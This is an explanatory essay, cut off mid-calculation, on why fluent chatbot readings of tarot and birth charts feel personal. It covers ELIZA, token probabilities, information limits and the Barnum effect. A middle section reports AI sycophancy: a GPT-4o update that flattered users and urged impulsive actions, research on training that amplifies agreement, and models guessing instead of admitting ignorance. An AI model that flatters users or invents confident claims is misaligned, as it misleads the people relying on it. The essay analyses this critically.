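# Why fluent AI answers about personal matters seem to show understanding

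## What it means for a chatbot to seem to understand someone

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to interpret tarot cards and birth charts and to talk through decisions about work, money and love. The answers are fluent and confident, and many users feel that the chatbot understands their lives. Fortune-telling is common even without AI. *Interpretive Cultures* (Prock, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of tarot readers who work with AI, cites a 2025 Pew study which found that 30% of Americans use astrology, tarot or fortune tellers at least once a year. A chatbot adds a reply in the user's own terms, within seconds and at any hour. Whether that reply shows understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word for several things that can occur separately.

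Suppose a woman named Dana tells a chatbot: "My birthday is 14 March 1991. I dread Mondays. Should I leave my job?" The chatbot replies: "With your Sun in Pisces, you pick up the mood of a room before anyone has spoken, and you give more than most people notice. The Monday dread makes sense: you have outgrown a role that once felt safe. Part of you wants security, and part of you already knows it is time to go. After your birthday in March, a door opens. Trust yourself to walk through it."

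This is a reading, an answer presented as a description of a person's character, situation or future. Dana may well find that it fits, but the sign and the March birthday follow from the date she typed, and "dread" is a word she used herself. The rest is about things she never mentioned, and nobody has checked it.

The reply comes from a language model, a program that a company has trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The model writes by making these predictions over and over. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its chatbot Claude, so Dana's message is roughly twenty tokens long. A model that has only learned to predict text is not especially good at answering questions, so companies add post-training to turn it into an assistant. In one common method, people rank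 alternative replies, and the training then pushes the model towards the kind they ranked higher. People can reward a reassuring tone, like the one in Dana's reading, by ranking replies that have it above others.

The model writes from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. Anthropic compares the context to a working memory. Anything the model writes that is specific to Dana has to come from that text or be a guess.

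When chatbot companies talk about memory, they mean that the service keeps notes or summaries from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes how this changed in ChatGPT. The first version, in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking the system to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats without any such request, and the 2026 version produces a summary that the user can read and correct. Remembered details can also come from files and connected apps, according to an OpenAI help page. So if Dana complained in October about a manager who took credit for her work, a reading in December might mention him. She could easily find that uncanny if she had forgotten telling the chatbot about him.

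### Four meanings of "it understands me"

If Dana tells a friend that the chatbot really understands her, she could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | In Dana's case | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels understood (perceived understanding) | The reply strikes her as true of her | Ratings and interviews |
| The system holds information about the user | Her birth date and her dread of Mondays are in the context | Inspection of the context and stored notes; tests of recall |
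| The system draws correct conclusions (accurate inference) | She has in fact outgrown her job | Comparison of its statements with independently known facts |
| The system grasps meaning as a person does | It knows what dread is | No agreed test |

Users' ratings of how well a chatbot understands them are easy to over-interpret. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), researchers varied the "thinking" text that a chatbot displayed to its users. The chatbot averaged 71.6 on a scale of understanding and trust when this text emphasised expertise, and 61.7 when there was no thinking text. Because the researchers had changed what the chatbot displayed, the ten-point rise doesn't show that it had worked out anything more about its users. The scale also combines understanding with trust, so a user who merely found the display competent would raise the score.

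*PAIR* (2026) compares users' ratings more directly with the errors of the system they rated, a conversational agent that estimated people's emotions in real time. Users gave the agent an average of 5.45 out of 7 for understanding, but these ratings showed little correspondence with the error in its numerical estimates. Users never saw those estimates, so the mismatch doesn't show that they judged badly. They were rating the conversation, and fourteen of them said they valued clarifying and follow-up questions. The ratings also clustered fairly tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.81, which leaves less room for a correlation to show, but nobody could have used them to tell when the system was right.

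The same gap exists between people. Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), in *Toward understanding understanding*, reviewed relationship research and concluded that feeling understood is "only modestly related" to actually being understood. But Pollmann and Finkenauer, in *Investigating the Role of Two Types of Understanding in Relationship Well-Being*, compared the feeling of mutual understanding with accurate knowledge of a partner and concluded that the feeling matters more to how well a relationship goes. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (2024) focuses on people's beliefs about being known for the same reason. A high rating from Dana would therefore be good evidence about her experience, and might predict whether she comes back, but it would be poor evidence about her job.

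Whether a system holds information is easier to determine, since someone can check what it has stored. Holding information is roughly what OpenAI means when it describes memory as a way of "knowing you". Stored information can still be wrong. In OpenAI's own example, a user mentions being in Singapore, flies home, and then gets suggestions for take-out in Singapore. A service could also keep Dana's birth date for years without drawing any correct conclusion from it.

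Of the three that can be measured, accurate inference is the hardest to measure, because it requires a definite statement and an independent fact to check it against. Much of Dana's reading provides neither. "A door opens" after March could describe a job offer, a new friend or a change of mood, so it can hardly turn out false. Other statements may be true of her but also of nearly everyone else. People tend to accept such general descriptions as specially true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A fair count of accurate statements has to allow for how often the same statements would be true of a stranger.

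Many users already doubt that chatbots grasp meaning as a person does. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* Almost all regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation, and most thought a chatbot could neither share a feeling nor care about anyone. They still inferred understanding when a chatbot went beyond repeating their words, remembered details, or asked a perceptive follow-up question. The researchers recruited only users who had at some point perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the sample leaves out people who find chatbots cold. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), an interview study of LGBTQ+ people and AI advice, participants likewise separated a chatbot's ability to recall facts from its ability to understand feelings, and they disagreed far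 more about whether it could understand feelings.

### ELIZA

Even a simple program can produce some of those signs. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method in full. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and swapped "I" with "you" and "my" with "your". It then tried the templates listed for the highest-ranking keyword in order until one fitted, split the sentence to match, and put one of the parts into a stock phrase. In Weizenbaum's example, "I am very unhappy these days", a template recognises "I am" and a matching rule puts "How long have you been" in front of the rest, which gives "How long have you been very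 unhappy these days?" The rule treats any words after "I am" the same way, whatever they mean.

Dana's "I dread Mondays" would have received a worse reply. The script's templates for "I" matched words such as "want", "am", "feel" and "can't". Since none of these fit, the program would have used a final template that accepted anything and answered "You say you dread Mondays". If the same template came up again, the reply would be "Can you elaborate on that". For a sentence with no keyword, the script had remarks such as "Please go on". The largest set Weizenbaum had tried by then had about fifty keywords.

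Another device produced the most striking line in the published conversation. When "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworked copy for later. Near the start, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come. Much later she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, so the program prints the stored sentence, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply reads like a therapist making a connection. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that this was the only real continuity in the dialogue. Every other reply responded to the sentence just before it, and readers who found the exchange smooth had supplied the continuity themselves.

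The published transcript can be checked, because a researcher and an archivist found an early version of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting it to run again in December 2024 on an emulated computer of the period. With the published script, it reproduced the famous conversation except in two places. It also crashed when anyone typed a number, so it would probably have crashed on Dana's birth date.

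People responded to ELIZA as if it listened. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. These are anecdotes without counts, and the setting made the program more convincing. Weizenbaum instructed subjects to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse.

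Weizenbaum chose the role of psychiatrist with care. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep "his sense of being heard and understood". The speaker credits the other party with insight and background knowledge, and Weizenbaum called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

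### What has changed since ELIZA

A modern chatbot differs from ELIZA in more than grammar. Weizenbaum had put in by hand what little ELIZA contained about the world. The script answered "Everybody hates me" with "Can you think of anyone in particular" because he had guessed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind. A present-day language model has learned from an enormous quantity of text, including astrologers' writing about Pisces, career advice, and many thousands of complaints about Mondays. It also has the whole conversation in its context, whereas ELIZA discarded nearly everything a user typed.

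Weizenbaum proposed testing whether a program understands by checking whether it can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told, since a program can keep a conversation going without understanding it. His example was a man who says he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A program that understood should infer, tentatively, that the man is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not do this. Current models do it easily, and from Dana's three sentences they can work out that she is in her mid-thirties, employed and unhappy at work. ELIZA's limits therefore no longer show how far a program can make such inferences, and current models have to be measured to find out.

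The user's side of the exchange has changed less. People still read purpose and insight into a reply that leaves room for them. Apt questions and details the user gave earlier provide far more to build on than "Please go on" did.

Weizenbaum also argued in 1967 that no completely reliable test of understanding exists even between humans, because it would require sharing the other person's entire life. People understand one another within acceptable tolerances, which depend on the purpose. The reading may be good enough if Dana wants company on a Sunday night, but if she wants to know whether to resign, it lacks almost everything relevant, such as her savings, her prospects elsewhere and what exactly goes wrong on Mondays.

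### Why fortune-telling is a revealing case

When ordinary advice seems to fit someone, it is hard to say why. If Dana had described her job for an hour, an apt answer might reflect sound reasoning from good evidence. Tarot removes part of that difficulty because a reader shuffles a deck of 78 cards and draws some at random. Prock and colleagues write that this procedure deliberately severs any causal link between the question and the result, whereas in clinical evaluation the material being interpreted is causally connected to the question. If Dana draws the Magician, which readers associate with resourcefulness and creativity, a chatbot can tell her that she already has the skills to move on. Another shuffle would give her a different card and message, even though nothing about her job had changed.

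The cards, then, cannot be what makes a reading fit. Prock and colleagues say the model can still use the text it has absorbed about tarot and human life, the wording of the user's request, and possibly stored memory. Dana also contributes, because she decides what "a door opens" refers to. Some practitioners hold that the draw is not truly random. This can be tested, because if they are right, readings of the cards a person drew should fit better than readings of cards that someone secretly swapped in.

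Birth charts are harder to assess than random draws because a birth date reveals a person's age. The position of the Sun in March 1991 has no known bearing on Dana's work, but someone who is 35 has quite possibly been working for a decade or more, so "a role that once felt safe" is a likelier guess for her than for a 19-year-old student. A model can use her age this way without astrology. To find out whether the chart itself contributes anything, a researcher would have to compare Dana's reading with one for somebody born in the same year under a different sign.

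## How predicting the next word produces a reading that fits

A language model writes a reading the same way it writes a recipe or a cover letter, one token at a time. The chatbot's software feeds it the operator's instructions and Dana's message as one sequence of tokens. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. The software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token at random, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end, which takes about a hundred rounds for a reply as long as the one Dana received. Many current models first write some reasoning in the same way, and that reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer.

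### One word of Dana's reading

The step from scores to probabilities uses a formula called softmax. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Dana had typed only her birth date and asked what the year would bring, and the model has written "you have outgrown a" so far. A real model would score every token in its vocabulary, but this example uses only three, with invented scores of 2 for "friendship", 1 for "role" and 0 for "city". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

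Adding "I dread Mondays" to her message raises the score for "role", because people who complain about Mondays in the text the model learned from are usually complaining about work. If that score rises from 1 to 3 and the other two stay the same, "role" becomes by far the most likely word.

| Next word | Score, birth date only | Probability | Score with "I dread Mondays" | Probability (rounded) |
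|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendship | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.26 |
| role | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.71 |
| city | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |

A model learns to link Mondays with jobs during training, and it learns the same kind of link for any phrasing that people commonly use about work. Dana recognises her job when she reads that she has outgrown a role, but her own sentence made "role" a likely word.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured such shifts in real models. They gave each model a multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the scores for the letters at the point where the answer would begin. The "gap" is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the added sentence reduces that lead. In Dana's example,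 "friendship" led "role" by 1 and the push was 2, so the likeliest word changed. A push smaller than the gap would have left "friendship" in front, though with a lower probability. Every model they tested gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, even before any post-training.

### Why asking twice can give opposite answers

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with all the earlier tokens in place. For a context x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

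P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one early pick can steer everything that follows. Suppose the reading has reached "part of you already knows it is time to", and the model gives "go" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4. If Dana asks the same question in two separate conversations, the chance that she gets one of each is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The likely continuations of "go" are about doors opening and trusting herself, while those of "wait" are about patience and the value of what she has built. Each reading includes good-sounding reasons for its advice, but the model generated those reasons after a random draw had determined the advice.

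Operators can make the draw less random by lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax is applied. A temperature below 1 increases the lead of the most likely token. At 0.5, the first set of probabilities in the table would change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Near zero, Dana would get almost the same reading every time, but it would be no better founded, since the model would still have only her few sentences to go on. Small changes in her wording would also change the scores, as the Monday example shows. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people who use chatbots for divination check readings by repeating the question or putting it to a second model. Agreement proves little, because two models trained on similar text will tend to make similar guesses, though disagreement is a useful warning.

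If the chatbot also draws the tarot card, the user's question can affect which card comes up. When Dana shuffles a real deck, her question has no effect on the draw. A chatbot can imitate this by calling a random-number generator. Otherwise, it predicts the card's name as it does the rest of its text, and her question affects that name's score. Tarot books associate the Eight of Cups with walking away from something, so a question about leaving a job can make that card more likely, and the card would then suit the question because the question had influenced the draw.

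### What the model learns from text

The scores come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the company runs the model over a huge body of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. A measure called the loss records how badly it did. For a text of T tokens w₁ to w_T, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the first set of probabilities in the table, the loss on that word would be 0.41 if the writer had written "friendship", 1.41 for "role" and 2.41 for "city". After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

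This procedure teaches a model much that is true, because writers get many things right. In text that mentions 14 March and a star sign, the sign is nearly always Pisces, so predicting "Pisces" lowers the model's loss. The training text also contains many sentences like "you give more than most people notice", but it almost never records who read them or whether they were true of that person. Reducing the loss therefore makes the model more likely to produce the sentences that astrologers write, whether or not they describe anyone correctly. Astrologers have presumably kept using the sentences that their clients liked.

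### The limit on what a reading can contain

Information theory sets a limit on how much a reading can reveal, and the limit applies however good the model is, and whatever one thinks about whether prediction can amount to understanding. Let L stand for the facts of Dana's life, X for the context and Y for the reply. The mutual information I(L;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about L. It is zero if the reply would have been equally likely whatever her life was like. If the model's training held nothing about Dana, then

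I(L;Y) ≤ I(L;X)

The reply can't carry more information about Dana's life than the context did, a result called the data-processing inequality. The reply depends only on the context, the trained model and the random draws. The draws are unrelated to Dana. Under the stated condition, so is the model, although it contains knowledge about people in general and can use it to interpret her message. Anything the reply reveals about her in particular must therefore have come from the context, X.

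In an invented example, half of the people who ask a chatbot about their jobs would be better off leaving. Of those people, 80% mention dreading work, compared with 20% of the others. Knowing whether a given person should leave takes one bit of information, and the message supplies 0.28 bits. A perfect reasoner with only this message would be right 80% of the time. No model could do better, though fluent writing could make its guess sound certain. If the random draws make the reply state the opposite of the reasoner's conclusion one time in ten, the reply is right 74% of the time and carries 0.17 bits.

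Adding a card from a shuffled deck to X does not increase I(L;X). A birth chart also adds no information beyond the date, time and place of birth used to calculate it. Even if astrology worked, anything the chart could reveal about Dana would already be in those details.

The limit concerns averages, so a model can still be right about someone by luck. If half of all 35-year-olds have outgrown their jobs, a model that tells every 35-year-old so will be right half the time while conveying no information about any of them. The limit also allows a reading to tell Dana something she hadn't noticed. Suppose she has told the chatbot three times over two months that she slept well, each time in a week when her manager was away. The pattern is in the context, so a model can point it out.

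The condition about training matters mainly for people with a public record. If a well-known politician asks for a reading, the model may have learned about her divorce and lost elections from news stories, in which case the inequality no longer holds in this form. A web search during the conversation is simpler to handle because its results become part of X.

### What gets through

The largest part of X is usually what the user says. If a user asks whether to leave her job, the reply "Part of you already knows it is time to go" sounds perceptive, but she would hardly have asked if she felt no wish to go. Her reactions also become part of X. If she answers the first reading with "no, my job is fine, it's my boss", the next reply can be about authority and recognition, and it will probably fit better. Stored memory works the same way over a longer period.

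A fortune-telling service's form gives the model further clues, starting with the user's age. Saturn takes roughly 29 years to orbit the Sun, and astrologers attach great importance to the "Saturn return", when the planet comes back to where it was in the sky at a person's birth. A model that tells a 29-year-old that she is rethinking her career and her commitments is making a reasonable guess from her age and wording it as astrology. Her place of birth suggests a first language and a culture. If it is far from where she lives now, she has moved, and a line about "feeling between two worlds" has a fair chance of being true of her. The date format is also a clue, since people who write "14 March" are less likely to be American than people who write "March 14".

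None of this requires deception or a hidden source of knowledge, but it does make the accurate lines in a reading hard to interpret. When one strikes Dana, she would have to check everything she typed, including the form and any stored notes, before concluding that the chatbot had no ordinary way to produce it.

### Why the reading is warm and agreeable

Pretraining alone would produce many kinds of continuation to Dana's message, including a sceptical forum reply or a second question from another worried employee. Post-training makes some kinds far more likely than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals,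 and adjusts the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The last of these can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user thinks or wants to hear, whether or not it is warranted. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In this method, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people will choose. In the usual version, the difference between two replies' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. A difference of 1 means that they choose the better-rated reply about 73% of the time. Training then changes the probability of each reply according to

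new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the company optimises. This is almost the same arithmetic as softmax, with the reward added to the score.

Suppose Dana writes that her chart proves she should resign. Before this stage, the model would agree in 30% of its replies and correct her in the rest. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1. Agreement then rises from 30% to 54% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 2. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would fall to 14% with β at 1. So a moderate preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, and the direction depends on which reply they prefer. A model that almost never agreed before this stage would change little, because it would have few agreeing replies to make more likely.

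Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on those prompts and fell on the others. The reward favoured the truth on most prompts, but these questions had known answers, which gave a rater or reward model some chance of spotting an error. Nobody rating Dana's reading could check whether she had outgrown her job, so tone, fluency and agreement count for more.

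This went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that stored memory made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

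OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The episode fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users do with a thumbs-up button, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt.

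But preference training may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using copies that the developers had published from every stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. One of the tests, which is similar to a reading, uses mostly requests for personal advice and measures how often the reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

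| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the rise happens when the model learns to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' preferences. They studied models of three to eight billion parameters with open training recipes. None of those recipes has been shown to resemble the one behind the April update, so the finding doesn't refute OpenAI's account of its own product. But it suggests that much of the warmth and agreement would remain if the thumbs-up signal were removed.

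Yao and colleagues found a more mixed result in 13 saved copies of models from five families. Every model that had only been pretrained deferred to claims in the prompt. But when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often gave way too, but their test used rebuttals that grew more forceful and cited evidence, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. Both kinds of sycophancy help a reading fit. Deference brings it into line with what Dana has already hinted, and if she objects, the model tends to revise it in her favour.

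### Why the reading has no gaps

A tarot spread often has set positions, such as past influence, present concern and future trajectory, and a birth chart has a place for every planet. A reply that left some of these positions blank would look unfinished, and raters comparing two replies are unlikely to prefer it. Ordinary grading also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it.

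Birth charts show the consequences of this. A model can easily give the Sun's sign, because it depends almost entirely on the date and appears often in the training text. The Moon moves through a sign in a little over two days, so its sign can depend on the hour. The rising sign, the one coming up over the eastern horizon at the moment of birth, changes about every two hours and also depends on the place. Finding it requires converting local time correctly, including any summer time in force that year, and then doing some trigonometry. Few texts will contain the answer for Dana's minute and town of birth. A model that only predicts the next word may write "Scorpio rising" because a sign has to come next, and a blind guess among twelve signs is right about one time in twelve. A model can get the answer right if it runs an astronomical program, or if a service computes the chart first and puts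 the result into the context. The finished sentence looks the same in each case, so a reader who hasn't checked the chart can't tell whether the sign was guessed or calculated.

Dana also never gave her time of birth, so in her case the right answer is that nobody can tell. How often current models say so when they lack an answer is something that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, tries to measure. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as

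incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

so it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right. A model that answered 75 questions out of 100 correctly and had a rate of 60% would have given 15 wrong answers, and partial answers or none to the other 10.

The rates differ widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. On the same version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was third lowest at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. A model with wide knowledge can also have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy,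 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong, which is over half of the questions it didn't get right.

Models also differed widely in April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the November ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting others.

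The spread shows that next-token prediction doesn't make guessing unavoidable. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it likely. The firm's net score encourages this by subtracting a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. A one-in-twelve guess at a rising sign has an expected value of +0.08 points under ordinary grading and −0.83 under the net score. A model trained on the net score would do better to ask Dana what time she was born.

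These rates come from questions with definite answers, and a model that declines to invent a legal precedent may still describe a stranger's character if she asks. Nobody can look up the statements in a reading, so the guessing rate for readings could be higher than for any of the firm's 42 topics. Dana can lower the risk a little by giving her time of birth and asking the chatbot to compute the chart with a program, which would at least make the astronomy right.

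## Why people accept general statements as personal

Correcting the astronomy in Dana's reading would change little, because "You give more than most people notice" doesn't depend on the hour of her birth. She would probably agree with it under any star sign. Psychologists had studied this kind of agreement for decades before chatbots could write horoscopes.

### One description for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick Bertram Forer played on his introductory psychology class. He had mentioned a questionnaire of his about hobbies, reading and ambitions, and the students asked to take it. A week after 39 of them filled it in, he gave each one a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and he had taken most of them from a newsstand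 astrology book.

The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The mean was 4.26. Sixteen students gave it a 5, and only five rated it below 4. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13, or 78%. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, and the same number agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

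Only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the 16 who rated the sketch as perfect couldn't confirm every statement in it. Students also rated the questionnaire highly, though it wasn't used to produce the sketch. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that once a description matches people's view of themselves to some minimum degree, they tend to accept all of it and then the method behind it. A user who likes four lines of a reading could come to trust the fifth line, or astrology, in the same way.

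The experimenter tested only one class, which he taught himself, and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the wording, the names on the sheets or the students' trust in their teacher affected the ratings. The students weren't necessarily gullible, either. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the later research in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and pointed out that people accept many such statements because they fit. A student who agrees that she is self-critical is probably right, but she is wrong to conclude that the questionnaire revealed something particular to her.

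The name "Barnum effect" refers to the showman P. T. Barnum, who liked to offer a little something for everybody. In 1956 the psychologist Paul Meehl applied it to descriptions that people can hardly reject because they are vague, flattering, widely true or "double-headed", attributing both a trait and its opposite to the same person. *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics* uses Meehl's idea to explain why many adults recognise themselves in popular accounts of people with alcoholic parents, although research has found no marked personality differences in that group.

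### What makes people accept a description

Dickson and Kelly found good evidence that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. The reason is less clear, because making a statement unflattering also changes how many people it is true of. For example, someone may reject "you are often cruel" because it is false, rather than because it is unflattering.

People also usually accept a description more readily when they are told it is about them. In several experiments, researchers gave everyone the same sketch but told some people it was "for you" and others that it was true of people in general. In *Cold Reading* (1977), the psychologist Ray Hyman put typical ratings at between 3 and 4 out of 5 for the general label and around 4.5 for the personal one. He also described an experiment with a supposed astrologer, in which people who were told the sketch was generally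 true rated it about 3.2. Those who had given their year and month of birth rated it 3.76, and those who had also given the day rated it higher still. Dana typed her full date of birth, so she had a similar reason to expect something personal.

People can recognize that a description is general if someone asks them whether it would fit others too. In a 1977 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, students rated a general sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, said that it didn't describe them as unique individuals and would fit their classmates equally well. In a later experiment, students found a general sketch more accurate than feedback from a real personality test, but less specific to them. Asking only about accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people think a description is specific to them. If Dana asked herself whether the reading would also fit her sister, she might judge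 it differently.

The evidence on authority is mixed. Hyman held that people will accept even inaccurate readings from someone with prestige. Dickson and Kelly concluded that the status of the person giving the description matters little unless the description is unfavourable. In one comparison, sketches from admittedly inexperienced students averaged 4.05 and those from a psychologist 4.38, a difference too small to be reliable. Handwritten sketches and computer printouts also did about equally well.

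An experiment by Hyman and his students in the 1950s may explain part of the disagreement. They gave everyone the same sketch, but told half the participants that it came from astrology and the other half that it came from a new Harvard personality test. The two groups agreed with the individual statements equally, but the test group rated the sketch as a whole more highly. The astrology group, who had been given a reason to be suspicious, explained that the statements were so general that they would fit anyone. Hyman varied the prestige of the method, whereas most of the studies in the review varied the prestige of the person.

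Later researchers have adapted these designs to software. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), people all received the same report from a fictitious algorithm and rated its accuracy 6.71 out of 9. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) found that people believed invented predictions more when they were favourable than when they were unfavourable.

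### How many hits to expect

Suppose a reading contains ten statements that are each true of 80% of people, which is close to the acceptance rate in Forer's class. On average, eight of them will be true of any given person. If the statements are independent, the chance that at least seven are true is the sum of the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten:

0.201 + 0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 ≈ 0.88

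So 88% of people would find at least seven statements that fit them in a reading written for no one in particular. Real statements overlap, since people who feel insecure also tend to doubt their decisions. This overlap leaves the average at eight matches but makes very high and very low numbers of matches more common.

When a reading makes many specific guesses, some can be right by chance. If a long reading, or several short ones, made thirty independent guesses such as "you changed schools when you were nine", each with a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one striking hit would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. On average, 1.5 guesses would be right and 28.5 wrong, and the user may soon forget the wrong ones. Li and colleagues partly attribute social media posts about "scarily" accurate AI readings to this kind of selective memory.

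How much a hit should impress anyone depends on how much likelier it would be if the system had real insight, meaning that it had worked out something about this person beyond what she told it. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(hit | insight) / P(hit | no insight)

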